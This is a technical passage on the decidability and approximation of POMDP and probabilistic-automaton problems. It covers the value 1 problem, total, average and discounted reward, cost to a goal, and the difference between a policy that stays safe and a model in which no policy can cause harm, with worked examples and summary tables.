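The value of a probabilistic automaton is the reachability value of the corresponding blind POMDP. Fijalkow proved that no algorithm can answer "yes" for every automaton with value 1 and "no" for every automaton with value at most 1/2, even if it is allowed to give either answer or run forever when the value is between 1/2 and 1.

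An algorithm that computed the value with an error below 1/4 would return more than 3/4 in the first case and less than 3/4 in the second. It could tell the two cases apart, so it can't exist either.

The theorem still holds if we replace 1/2 with any smaller positive number. Suppose we run ten copies of an automaton on the same word, each with independent coin flips, and accept only if all ten accept. A word with acceptance probability $p$ is then accepted with probability $p^{10}$, so a value of 1 stays at 1, while a value of at most 1/2 falls below 0.001. Adding more copies brings this bound as close to 0 as we like.

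Condon and Lipton had already obtained a similar result in 1989. For any two constants $\alpha < \beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can answer "yes" whenever the value is at least $\beta$ and "no" whenever it is at most $\alpha$. Their proof uses coin-tossing automata whose best plans succeed with probability either above 0.99 or below 0.01, which directly covers constants between 0.01 and 0.99. For constants closer to 0 and 1, Rote suggests a majority vote among an odd number of copies. With three copies, 0.99 becomes about 0.9997 and 0.01 becomes about 0.0003.

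Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 0.49. A program that always prints 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. No algorithm does noticeably better than that program in the worst case.

### Turning a small advantage into near-certainty

Fijalkow's proof converts a tiny advantage over 1/2 into a success probability close to 1. It uses a small automaton that he simplified from one by Gimbert and Oualhadj. We can think of the automaton as a game with two actions, "check" and "trial", in which the agent sees nothing.

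1. At the start, "check" tosses a hidden fair coin, which puts the game in either a winning branch or a losing branch.
2. In the winning branch, each "trial" keeps the game there with probability $x$ and otherwise sends it back to the start. In the losing branch, each "trial" keeps the game there with probability $1-x$ and otherwise sends it back to the start.
3. The next "check" ends the game if it is still in a branch, with a win in the winning branch and a loss in the losing branch. If the game has gone back to the start, this "check" tosses a new coin instead.

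Let a round consist of one check and $n$ trials. At the end of the round, the game is still in the winning branch with probability $\frac12 x^n$ and still in the losing branch with probability $\frac12 (1-x)^n$. Otherwise the round was indecisive, and the agent can try again at no cost except time. Over many rounds, the probability of a win approaches

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-x}{x}\right)^n}$$

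If $x$ is above 1/2, $(1-x)/x$ is below 1, so its $n$-th power shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows. The agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing long rounds and playing enough of them.

For $x = 0.51$, the numbers come out as follows:

| Trials per round | Losing-to-winning ratio | Success probability approached | Average number of rounds to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
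| 1 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 | about 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | about $7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.98 | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | about $6 \times 10^{58}$ |

With 100 trials per round, the ratio is $(0.49/0.51)^{100}$, or about 0.018, so a decisive round is about 55 times as likely to be a win as a loss. But decisive rounds are so rare that the agent needs $10^{30}$ rounds to win with probability about 0.93, and twice as many to win with probability about 0.98. At a billion actions per second, $10^{30}$ rounds would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

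If $x$ is 1/2 or less, the game is never more likely to be in the winning branch than in the losing one, so no plan wins with probability above 1/2. The value therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 as soon as $x$ passes 1/2. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) uses the same automaton as an example of a value that is discontinuous in the transition probabilities. An engineer who has measured $x$ as 0.500, give or take 0.001, can't tell whether the value is 1/2 or 1.

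The jump disappears if there is a deadline. At each step, the games for $x = 0.5$ and $x = 0.500001$ behave differently with probability at most one in a million, so over 1,000 steps they differ with probability at most 0.001. No plan wins the first game with probability above 0.5, so no plan of 1,000 steps wins the second with probability above 0.501. Without a deadline, the second game has value 1, because any advantage is enough when the agent can wait as long as it likes for a decisive round.

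### Connecting the game to the emptiness problem

To prove the theorem, we take any automaton $A$ and ask whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/2. We replace each trial in the game with a run of $A$. The agent chooses a word $w$, plays its letters one by one, and finishes with an extra action, "end". In the winning branch, the game stays where it is if $A$ accepts $w$ and otherwise goes back to the start. In the losing branch, it stays if $A$ rejects $w$ and otherwise goes back. The number $x$ is now $A(w)$, so it depends on the word the agent chooses.

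If $A$ accepts some word with probability above 1/2, the agent can use that word in every trial, and the value of the game is 1. If no such word exists, no trial favours the winning branch, even if the agent uses a different word each time, so the value is at most 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would solve the emptiness problem, which is undecidable.

Rote found a gap in both published versions of the argument. Both rely on the false assumption that a plan can't win if the agent plays "check" without having played "end". Such a plan can win if a word leads $A$ back to its start state. But this is just as likely in the losing branch as in the winning one, so it can't raise the probability of winning above 1/2.

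Gimbert and Oualhadj's original construction tosses the hidden coin only once, before the first round, which makes the plan harder to design. If the agent plays too few rounds, the game is usually still undecided in the winning branch, which counts as a loss. If it plays too many, it almost certainly loses in the other branch, so it has to find a number in between. Fijalkow's version tosses a new coin each round, so extra rounds never do any harm.

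The construction doesn't need many states. Rote counts $2d+3$ states for the game if $A$ has $d$ states, even if we first adjust the acceptance probabilities to move the threshold to 1/2. The nine-state automata in the previous section therefore lead to games with 21 states.

But the plans become extremely long. To turn the tiny margin in the matching example into a success probability of 0.98, the agent would need about $4 \times 10^{15}$ trials per round, and the number of rounds would have more than a quadrillion digits.

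### Good plans can be confirmed, but their absence cannot

The search through longer and longer plans, described in the first section, eventually confirms every case in which the reachability value is above $\lambda$, because the best result so far is always a lower bound and these bounds converge to the value. Since the threshold problem is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm every case in which the value is at most $\lambda$.

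No method can produce upper bounds that converge to the value for every POMDP. If one did, we could approximate the value by waiting until the upper and lower bounds were within 0.01 of each other.

The gap theorem implies a stronger result about any method that computes correct upper bounds and may improve them the longer it runs. For every $\varepsilon$ above 0, there is a POMDP with a reachability value of at most $\varepsilon$ for which the method never produces an upper bound below 1. If there were no such POMDP for some $\varepsilon$, we could take an automaton whose value is either 1 or at most $\varepsilon$ and run the method alongside a search for a plan with a success probability above $\varepsilon$. An upper bound below 1 would rule out a value of 1, and finding such a plan would rule out a value of at most $\varepsilon$. One of these would always happen, so we could tell the two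 cases apart, which is impossible.

A verification method might therefore never rule out that an adversary can reach the bad states with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even when the adversary's best chance is one in a million. Mathematical proof has the same limit, because a computer can list every proof that follows from a given set of axioms. For any fixed set of true axioms, some POMDPs of this kind have no proof of a bound below 1.

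### The value 1 problem

The value 1 problem is to decide whether an automaton's value is 1, meaning that the agent can get as close to certain success as it likes (also called limit-sure success). According to Fijalkow and colleagues, Bertoni conjectured that the problem was decidable. It stayed open until 2010, when Gimbert and Oualhadj proved it undecidable. The game above shows why, since its value is 1 exactly when $A$ accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

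As in the episodic Tiger problem, the value can be 1 even if no single plan succeeds with probability 1. An algorithm can decide whether a blind agent has a finite plan that succeeds with probability 1. It only has to track the belief support, the set of states with positive probability, and there are finitely many such sets. The support isn't enough to solve the value 1 problem, because the game has the same possible transitions for $x = 0.51$ as for $x = 0.49$, but its value is 1 in one case and 1/2 in the other.

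The value 1 problem is harder than the halting problem. Logicians classify undecidable problems by how many unlimited searches are nested in their definitions, a scheme called the arithmetical hierarchy. The question of whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2 involves one search, as does the halting problem. A value of 1 means that *for every* margin $\varepsilon$, *there is* a word with an acceptance probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. This nests one search inside another, which puts the problem in a class called $\Pi^0_2$. Chadha and colleagues report that the value 1 problem is complete for this class, meaning that every other problem in the class can be translated into it, including the problem of whether a program halts on every possible input.

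A hypothetical device that solves the halting problem illustrates the difference. It could answer the threshold question for any $\lambda$, and ten such answers, each halving the remaining interval, would determine the value to within 0.001. It could also check whether the value is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. A single "no" would prove that the value is below 1, but no finite number of "yes" answers would prove that it is 1. Completeness implies that no other way of using the device would decide whether the value is 1 either.

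Deciding the opposite question, whether the value is below 1, is equivalent to deciding whether 1 is an isolated cut-point. *Probabilistic Automata with Isolated Cut-Points* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2013) proves that deciding isolation is complete for $\Sigma^0_2$, the class of problems whose negations are in $\Pi^0_2$. A short survey, *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014), places the value 1 problem itself in $\Sigma^0_2$, but this appears to be a mix-up between the problem and its negation.

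The survey also connects the problem to tasks that never end. Suppose an agent must repeat the same task forever, and a single failure is final. If the value of the task is 1, the agent can take more care each time and succeed with probability 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 and so on. Its chance of never failing is the product of these numbers, about 0.89. If the value is below 1, even 0.9999, the product shrinks to 0 whatever the agent does. So no algorithm can decide, for every such task, whether the agent has any chance of never failing.

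The difficulty remains even without exact transition probabilities, which no one knows in practice. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2017), in *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata*, studied automata that specify only which transitions are possible and leave their probabilities open. They proved that no algorithm can separate the automata that have value 1 for every choice of probabilities from those that have value 1 for none. Giving each probability as a range doesn't help either, because an algorithm for that version would separate the same two groups.

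## Total, average and discounted reward

Planning researchers often describe a task with rewards instead of a set of target states. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, examines how hard it is to compute the best policy for such tasks. If the agent sees the state, this takes polynomial time, whether the objective is the reward over a fixed number of steps, the discounted reward or the average reward. If the state is hidden and the number of steps is fixed, the problem is still decidable, though probably much slower to solve. The paper leaves open how hard the problem is when the state is hidden and the number of steps is unlimited.

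In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that the threshold problem is undecidable for total, average and discounted reward, and also for avoiding a set of bad states. They did this by reducing the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata to planning. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), applies the result to a broad class of problems in which the agent has no fixed deadline and only probabilistic information about the state.

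An algorithm can at least approximate the best value for discounted reward, but not for total or average reward.

### Rewards for reaching the target

Reachability is easy to express as a total reward. We make the target a state that the agent can never leave, give a reward of 1 when the agent enters it, and give no reward otherwise. The total reward is then 1 if the agent reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the target.

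For average reward, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the target. If it arrives at step 1,000 and stays forever, the thousand steps without reward matter less and less, and the average tends to 1. If it never arrives, the average is 0. The expected average is again the probability of reaching the target.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) uses these two reward schemes to extend Condon and Lipton's result, with its wide gap between high and low values, to rewards. No algorithm can therefore approximate the best total or average reward to within a small error. Because no value in this construction is near 1/2, it also doesn't matter whether the threshold problem requires a value "above 1/2" or "at least 1/2", a distinction that caused trouble in the matching proof.

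Total reward may be infinite, or it may never converge, as when the agent alternately gains and loses a point forever. Latha and colleagues avoid the second problem by allowing only non-negative rewards. Neither problem causes the undecidability, since the agent in the construction receives a nonzero reward at most once.

Replacing the expected value with a more cautious measure doesn't make the problem decidable either. Latha and colleagues consider the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the average over the worst-performing fraction of runs, and entropic risk, which is an exponentially weighted average. In the construction, a run earns either a fixed reward or nothing, so each measure depends only on the probability of success. With a suitable reward, which has to be small for the variance measure, none of the measures falls when success becomes more likely. A threshold on any of them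 then becomes a threshold on the probability of success, so the threshold problem is undecidable for all three.

### Why the discounted threshold problem is undecidable

These rewards don't work with discounting, because a reward of 1 after $n$ steps is worth only $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a plan that succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.1 is worth about 0.09, while a plan that succeeds at step 1,000 with probability 0.99 is worth about 0.00004. A planner that maximizes discounted reward would prefer the first plan, even though it fails 90% of the time.

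We can get round this by asking only whether some plan has a positive value. Take any probabilistic automaton and let the agent play its letters for a reward of 0. The agent can end the run at any time with an action "stop", which earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and loses 1 otherwise. If the agent plays a word $w$ of $n$ letters and then stops, its expected discounted reward is

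$$\gamma^n\bigl(A(w) - (1 - A(w))\bigr) = \gamma^n\,(2A(w) - 1)$$

The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the result smaller but cannot change its sign. If the agent never stops, it gets 0. Some plan therefore has a value above 0 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide whether such a word exists.

The argument works for every discount factor. Even with $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold problem is undecidable.

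The reduction also works for small models. Rote's fixed automaton has seven states and six actions, and it is undecidable whether some word $w$ has an acceptance probability $A(w)$ above 1/7. If "stop" earns 6 in the accepting state and loses 1 elsewhere, a plan that plays $w$ and then stops is worth $\gamma^n(7A(w) - 1)$, which is positive exactly when $A(w)$ is above 1/7. Adding the stop action and a dead-end state for finished runs gives a POMDP with eight states and seven actions. Its transitions and rewards are fixed, and only the initial belief varies.

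The theorem doesn't require negative rewards either. *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata* (2017) includes a version for non-negative rewards. We can get one from the argument above by adding 1 to the reward of every step, including the steps after the run has ended. This raises the value of every plan by $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the question becomes whether some plan has a value above 100.

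### Why the discounted value can still be approximated

If no single reward is larger than $R$ in size, then everything the agent earns or loses from step $N$ onwards changes the discounted sum by at most

$$\gamma^N R + \gamma^{N+1} R + \dots = \frac{\gamma^N R}{1-\gamma}$$

To approximate the value, we choose $N$ so that this bound is below the permitted error, then solve the problem for just the first $N$ steps, which an algorithm can do exactly because the horizon is finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of size at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, 917 steps are enough, because $0.99^{917}$ is just under 0.0001 and multiplying it by $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ gives a bound just under 0.01.

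Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes only 458 more steps, for a total of 1,375. With $\gamma = 0.999$, even an error of 0.01 requires 11,508 steps.

Truncation and undecidability are compatible because truncation fails only when the value equals the threshold. If the value is 0.003 above or below the threshold, the algorithm can determine which by making the error small enough. If the two are equal, it can keep reducing the error forever without reaching an answer. In the argument with the "stop" action, the agent can always get 0 by never stopping, so the value is exactly 0 whenever the correct answer is "no". The undecidability there comes entirely from having to distinguish an exact tie from a tiny advantage.

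The advantage can be extremely small. In Condon and Lipton's construction, the plan for a program that halts after ten steps contains about $8 \times 10^{60}$ copies of its record. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the end of that plan has a discounted value with more than $10^{58}$ zeros after the decimal point. Approximating that value as 0 is accurate enough for any purpose except answering the threshold question.

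Whether some plan is worth more than $\lambda$ is semi-decidable, because truncation eventually confirms that such a plan exists if there is one. Latha and colleagues list as an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if the value is *at least* $\lambda$. The argument above doesn't settle this, because the value in that model is always at least 0.

Discounting, like a deadline, removes the sudden jumps seen in the game with checks and trials. If two models behave differently with probability at most one in a million at each step, and rewards have size at most 1, their discounted values at $\gamma = 0.99$ differ by at most 0.02. An engineer who has measured the transition probabilities well can therefore trust the computed value to be approximately right.

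Latha and colleagues similarly prove that an algorithm can approximate the discounted value an agent can guarantee when an adversary chooses new transition probabilities at each step, within given limits. The algorithm truncates the problem, then writes the remaining question as a finite statement about polynomials, which a classical method by Alfred Tarski can decide.

### A claim that was too broad

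In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Madani and colleagues list discounted reward among the objectives they cover and say their results also apply to the corresponding approximation problems. That same year, Boutilier and colleagues wrote that finding even near-optimal solutions under discounting is undecidable. If "near-optimal" means within a given error of the best value, this is wrong, because truncating the horizon yields such a solution. Madani and colleagues corrected this in their 2003 abstract by limiting the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

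*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits the 1999 paper with proving undecidability for "all main rationality criteria". The claim is accurate because it concerns only whether a policy with value above a threshold exists.

### What discounting does to late disasters

Truncation works because discounting gives distant events very little weight, which is also why Bork and colleagues object to discounting as a measure of safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain disaster at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004. A penalty of 10,000 points for that disaster is worth only about 0.43 points at the start, so the best policy accepts the disaster in exchange for one point now. With rewards of size at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, the algorithm would stop at step 917, before reaching the disaster.

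A higher discount factor postpones the problem. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the disaster at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.37, but one at step 10,000 has a weight of about 0.00005.

The small weight is correct if the machine has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at every step. If the designer chose a discount factor of 0.99 only to make the computation manageable, the weight has nothing to do with how likely the disaster is.

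A discounted guarantee limits the probability of disaster in the near future. Suppose the discounted risk, which counts a disaster at step $t$ as $\gamma^t$, is at most 0.0001, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A disaster within the first 100 steps counts for at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so its probability is at most 0.0001 divided by 0.37, or about 0.0003. For the first 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives an uninformative bound above 1, so a policy that leads to certain disaster at step 1,000 would meet the guarantee.

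A designer might try to fix this by judging a policy by its worst runs. Conditional value-at-risk at 5% is the average result over the worst 5% of runs. Latha and colleagues show that its threshold problem is undecidable even with discounting. As before, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the target. If it succeeds with probability 0.95 or less, the worst 5% of runs all fail and their average is 0. If the probability is higher, some of those runs succeed and the average is positive, however late the success comes. Deciding whether the measure can be above 0 therefore means deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability above 0.95. An algorithm can still approximate the measure, because very late successes add almost nothing to it. Latha and colleagues list the threshold problem as open for the discounted versions of the variance measure and entropic risk.

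### Average reward and finite memory

Average reward gives the distant future its full weight, since the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect the average. No algorithm can approximate the best average, but *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves that for every POMDP and every positive margin of error, some finite-state controller comes within that margin of it. In a blind POMDP, the agent can come this close with a sequence of actions that eventually repeats the same block for ever.

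The proof for the blind case builds on a lemma by Venel and Ziliotto. The agent can bring its belief as close as it likes to one from which the best long-run average reward is as high as from the start. From that belief, there is an infinite plan whose average reward tends, with probability 1, to a number that depends only on the state the world was in when the plan began. The agent can group the possible starting states by this number, and then it only needs to track the set of states the world could have reached from each group. There are finitely many combinations of these sets, so the agent can choose long blocks of actions on this basis alone, and the blocks eventually repeat.

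A computer can therefore confirm every case in which the best average reward is above $\lambda$ by listing all finite-state controllers and computing the average reward of each until it finds one above $\lambda$. Each average is easy to compute because a POMDP with a fixed finite-state controller is a finite random process. The approximation problem for average reward is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

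The theorem gives no limit on how much memory a good controller needs. No algorithm can compute such a limit for every POMDP, just as none can compute a limit on the length of a successful plan.

Finite memory works this well specifically for average reward. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast average reward with parity objectives, which include requirements such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. For some parity objectives in a blind model, an agent with unlimited memory succeeds with probability 1, while every agent with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. When the agent can see the state, average reward is usually considered harder than parity objectives.

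If we multiply the best discounted value by $1-\gamma$, so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, the result tends to the best long-run average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Truncation lets us approximate the discounted value for every $\gamma$ below 1, but no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, how close to 1 $\gamma$ must be to approximate the average. In the example with $8 \times 10^{60}$ copies, $\gamma$ would have to be within $10^{-61}$ of 1 before a success at the end of the plan counted for even half its full weight. Likewise, the best average over $n$ steps tends to the best long-run average, but no algorithm can determine in general how large $n$ has to be.

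An engineer may want the average to be high in practically every run, not only in expectation. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) studies policies whose long-run average exceeds a given number with probability 1. If the agent has finite memory, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether it can, with probability 1, achieve the highest possible average, but no algorithm can decide whether it can achieve an average above a lower number such as 1/2.

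We can see why by letting the agent run an automaton over and over. Each letter takes two steps, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. An "end" action then pays 1 if the automaton has accepted and 0 if it hasn't, and restarts it. If the agent repeats a word $w$ of $n$ letters for ever, the average reward is, with probability 1,

$$\frac{n + A(w)}{2n + 1}$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when $A(w)$ is above 1/2. The agent can't bring the average above 1/2 by mixing different words unless at least one of them does so by itself.

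### The cost of reaching a goal

A robot must deliver a parcel with probability 1 while minimising the expected total cost, measured in energy, with no deadline or discounting. In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) found that whether the lowest expected cost can be approximated depends on the sign of the costs.

If every step costs at least 1, an algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal to within any permitted error. Suppose a fallback policy reaches the goal at an expected cost of at most $U$ from every belief from which certain success is still possible. The best policy then also has an expected cost of at most $U$, and since each step costs at least 1, the probability that it has not reached the goal after $k$ steps is at most $U/k$. Following the best policy for $k$ steps and then switching to the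 fallback therefore adds at most $U^2/k$ to the expected cost. With $U = 100$ and a permitted error of 1, planning 10,000 steps ahead is enough.

The remaining step is to find $U$. Whether success is certain depends only on the belief support, and there are finitely many supports. From each support that allows certain success, some series of lucky steps leads to the goal, and its length is at most exponential in the number of states. The chance of so many lucky steps in a row can be as small as a fixed fraction raised to that length. The agent may therefore have to wait for a time doubly exponential in the number of states, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues show that the lowest cost is this high in some models. They also report that their algorithm has an efficient stopping rule and does well on many standard examples.

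Allowing negative costs, which are rewards, makes the approximation impossible. Suppose the agent can run an automaton repeatedly, with letters that cost nothing. After each word, the agent gains 1 if the automaton accepts and loses 1 if it rejects, and it can go to the goal at any time. If some word has an acceptance probability of 0.51, playing it $k$ times before leaving has an expected cost of $-0.02k$, which falls without limit as $k$ grows. If no word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, the agent can do no better than leave at once, at a cost of 0. No algorithm can decide whether such a word exists, so none can decide whether the lowest expected cost is 0 or minus infinity.

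Even without negative costs, allowing zero-cost steps can make it impossible for any algorithm to approximate the lowest expected cost. Suppose each letter costs 0, and the agent then goes to the goal at a cost of 0 if the automaton has accepted and 1 if it hasn't. The expected cost of a word $w$ is $1 - A(w)$, so approximating the lowest cost would mean approximating the automaton's value, which the gap theorem rules out. If every step has a positive cost, very long plans cost too much to be optimal, much as discounting makes their later steps negligible.

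The exact threshold problem remains undecidable even when every step has a positive cost, because discounted problems can be converted to this form. The discounted model with the "stop" action is converted by charging 2 minus the reward at every step and moving the process to the goal with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. All costs are then 1, 2 or 3, and the agent is certain to reach the goal. Step $t$ happens with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total cost is $2/(1-\gamma)$ minus the discounted reward. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is therefore undecidable whether some policy has an expected cost below 200, although an algorithm can compute the lowest cost to within any given error.

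| Objective | Threshold problem | Approximation of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over a fixed number of steps | decidable | possible, and exact |
| Probability of reaching a target | undecidable | impossible |
| Total reward, no negative rewards | undecidable | impossible |
| Long-run average reward | undecidable | impossible, though near-optimal controllers with finite memory exist |
| Discounted reward | undecidable for "above $\lambda$", listed as open for "at least $\lambda$" | possible |
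| Cost to a goal, every step costs at least 1 | undecidable | possible |
| Cost to a goal, some steps free or with negative cost | undecidable | impossible |

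## Staying safe and being unable to cause harm

An agent can be safe in two different senses. Either it has a way of acting that avoids harm, or nothing it could do would cause harm. Let $B$ be a set of bad states and $\delta$ the highest probability of harm that we are prepared to accept. The planner's question is whether some policy avoids $B$ for ever with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\exists\,\sigma:\quad \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{the run never enters } B) \ge 1-\delta$$

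The verifier's question is whether every policy keeps the probability of entering $B$ below $\delta$:

$$\forall\,\sigma:\quad \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{the run ever enters } B) < \delta$$

In both formulas, $\sigma$ stands for a policy.

The planner's and verifier's questions can have opposite answers for the same model. In the episodic Tiger problem, let the bad state be "the agent has opened the tiger's door". An agent that listens for ever never reaches that state, so the planner's answer is yes, even for $\delta = 0$. But an agent could instead listen until the growls on one side lead by ten and then open that door, almost certainly finding the tiger. Waiting for a larger lead can bring the probability of finding it as close to 1 as we like, so the verifier's answer is no for every $\delta$ below 1.

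A yes to the planner's question is enough if we choose the policy and can rely on the agent to follow it. If an attacker or a fault may control what the agent does, we need a yes to the verifier's question.

Here, the lowest risk means the lowest probability of harm that any policy achieves, and the safety value is 1 minus that risk. The highest risk means the smallest number that no policy's probability of harm exceeds, which is the reachability value of $B$. An algorithm can approximate the lowest risk in every finite POMDP, but no algorithm can do this for the highest risk.

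But planning is not always easier than verification. Difficulty depends on whether the party choosing the actions is trying to stay out of a set of states or get into it. Giro (2010), in *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, considers a system that should send a message with probability at least 0.8, whatever resources become available. The environment controls the resources but cannot see the system's state. In the worst case, it acts like an opponent trying to keep the system out of the state "message sent" forever. This is a safety problem, so an algorithm can approximate the system's lowest probability of sending the message.

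| Claim | Probability to compute | Can an algorithm approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy avoids the bad states for ever | lowest probability of entering them | yes |
| Every policy avoids the bad states for ever | highest probability of entering them | no |
| Some policy reaches the goal | highest probability of reaching it | no |
| Every policy reaches the goal | lowest probability of reaching it | yes |

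### Why the exact safety question is undecidable

The approximation result comes from Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues' *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, which extends their 2025 book chapter. They also point out that the threshold problem remains undecidable when "reached" is replaced with "avoided", and the matching automaton shows why.

For any program, we use the pairs of strings that simulate it, except those that let the first row catch up once the program has halted. The agent must begin with the opening pair. If the program runs forever, the agent can keep adding pairs forever so that the two infinite rows are identical. If the program halts, no pair copies the final snapshot, so every infinite sequence of pairs produces a mismatch.

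The agent now plays pairs without ever stopping. Each of the two copies of the combined automaton reaches a verdict sooner or later, with probability 1. We let the run enter a bad state as soon as the first copy rejects or the second copy accepts. The probability of avoiding the bad states for ever is then

$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac14(\varphi - \psi)^2$$

where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the infinite binary fractions that the two rows spell. With a 1 inserted after every digit, different infinite rows always have different values. So some policy stays safe with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the program runs for ever, and no algorithm can decide this for every program.

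The threshold becomes more realistic if the run starts in a permanently safe state with probability 74/75. The question is then whether some policy stays safe with probability at least 0.99.

The question with "above" in place of "at least" needs a different construction. Let the agent play the letters of an automaton $A$, and let each letter end the run with probability 1/2. A fair coin then decides between a permanently safe state and a bad one. The agent can also play "stop", which is safe if $A$ is in an accepting state and harmful otherwise. If the agent plays a word $w$ of $n$ letters and stops, it avoids harm with probability

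$$\tfrac12 + 2^{-n}\left(A(w) - \tfrac12\right)$$

A policy that never stops avoids harm with probability 1/2. Some policy therefore stays safe with probability above 1/2 exactly when $A$ accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

As with discounted rewards, these questions are undecidable because no algorithm can always tell an exact tie from a tiny difference.

### Bounds on the lowest risk

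To approximate the lowest risk over an infinite run, an algorithm needs lower and upper bounds that converge to it. For each $n$, the lowest probability of harm within $n$ steps is a lower bound that the algorithm can compute exactly.

These lower bounds converge to the lowest risk only because the agent has finitely many actions. Bertrand and colleagues give an example with infinitely many. The agent begins by choosing a whole number $i$, and harm follows after exactly $i$ steps. For any deadline, the agent can choose a number beyond it, so the lowest risk by the deadline is 0. But every choice eventually leads to harm, so the lowest overall risk is 1.

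Giro rules this out for a blind agent with finitely many actions by considering the best plan for each deadline. There are infinitely many such plans but only finitely many possible first actions, so some action must come first in infinitely many of them. Infinitely many of those plans must also share a second action, and so on. The actions chosen this way form one endless plan whose risk equals the limit of the lower bounds, so this plan achieves the lowest risk exactly. Bertrand and colleagues note that the same holds for an agent with observations.

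To get an upper bound, we need a policy whose risk over an endless run we can calculate. For a blind agent, Giro uses plans that eventually repeat one block of actions forever. Such a plan leaves no choices to make, so the automaton becomes a finite random process whose risk is easy to compute. In a model with $d$ states, blocks of at most $2^d$ actions are enough to come as close as we like to the lowest risk. The runs that avoid harm eventually settle among states from which the repeated actions never lead to harm. Since $d$ states form only $2^d$ sets, the set of possible positions must recur, and the agent can repeat the actions between two occurrences.

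### An algorithm for agents with observations

An agent that receives observations has to react to them, so a single repeating block is no longer enough. Bertrand and colleagues use the belief MDP instead. Suppose we allow an error of $\varepsilon$ in the lowest risk, and let $\eta = \varepsilon/2$.

1. Find every certainly safe set of states. A set is certainly safe if one policy avoids harm with probability 1 from every state in it. There are finitely many sets, and an algorithm can check each one.
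2. Call a belief nearly safe if it gives a total probability of at least $1-\eta$ to some certainly safe set. From such a belief, the agent can follow the policy for that set with a risk of at most $\eta$.
3. Starting from the initial belief, follow every action and every possible observation for $n$ steps. End a branch when it reaches harm or a nearly safe belief.
4. Work backwards through this tree to find the lowest risk. Counting unfinished branches as safe gives a lower bound $l_n$, and counting them as harmful gives an upper bound $u_n$. Both calculations count nearly safe beliefs as having no risk.
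5. Increase $n$ until $u_n$ exceeds $l_n$ by at most $\eta$. The true lowest risk then lies between $l_n$ and $u_n + \eta$, which are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

Because the definition uses certainly safe sets, checking whether a belief is nearly safe only requires adding up a few probabilities. A simpler definition would call a belief nearly safe if the lowest risk from it is at most $\eta$, but checking that would require already knowing the risk that the algorithm is meant to find.

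The algorithm also yields a usable policy with risk at most $u_n + \eta$. The agent makes the choices used to compute $u_n$ until it reaches a nearly safe belief, then switches to the policy for the certainly safe set.

Bertrand and colleagues give a small example of why certainly safe sets alone are not enough. We can think of it as a machine that starts out either sound or cracked, each with probability 1/2. A sound machine stays sound. At each step, a cracked machine becomes sound, stays cracked or breaks, each with probability 1/3. The agent has only one action, and it receives the same signal at every step until the machine breaks. After $n$ signals, the agent believes that the machine is sound with probability

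$$\frac{3^n - 1}{3^n + 1}$$

A cracked machine eventually breaks with probability 1/2, so the total risk is 1/4. Only the sound state is certainly safe, but the belief in that state never reaches 1. If a surviving branch could end only once safety was certain, none would ever end, and the upper bound on the risk would be 1 at every depth.

With $\eta = 1/8$, a belief of at least 0.875 in the sound state is nearly safe, and the bounds come out as follows:

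| Signals | Belief that the machine is sound | Probability that it has broken, $l_n$ | $u_n$ without nearly safe beliefs | $u_n$ with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 |
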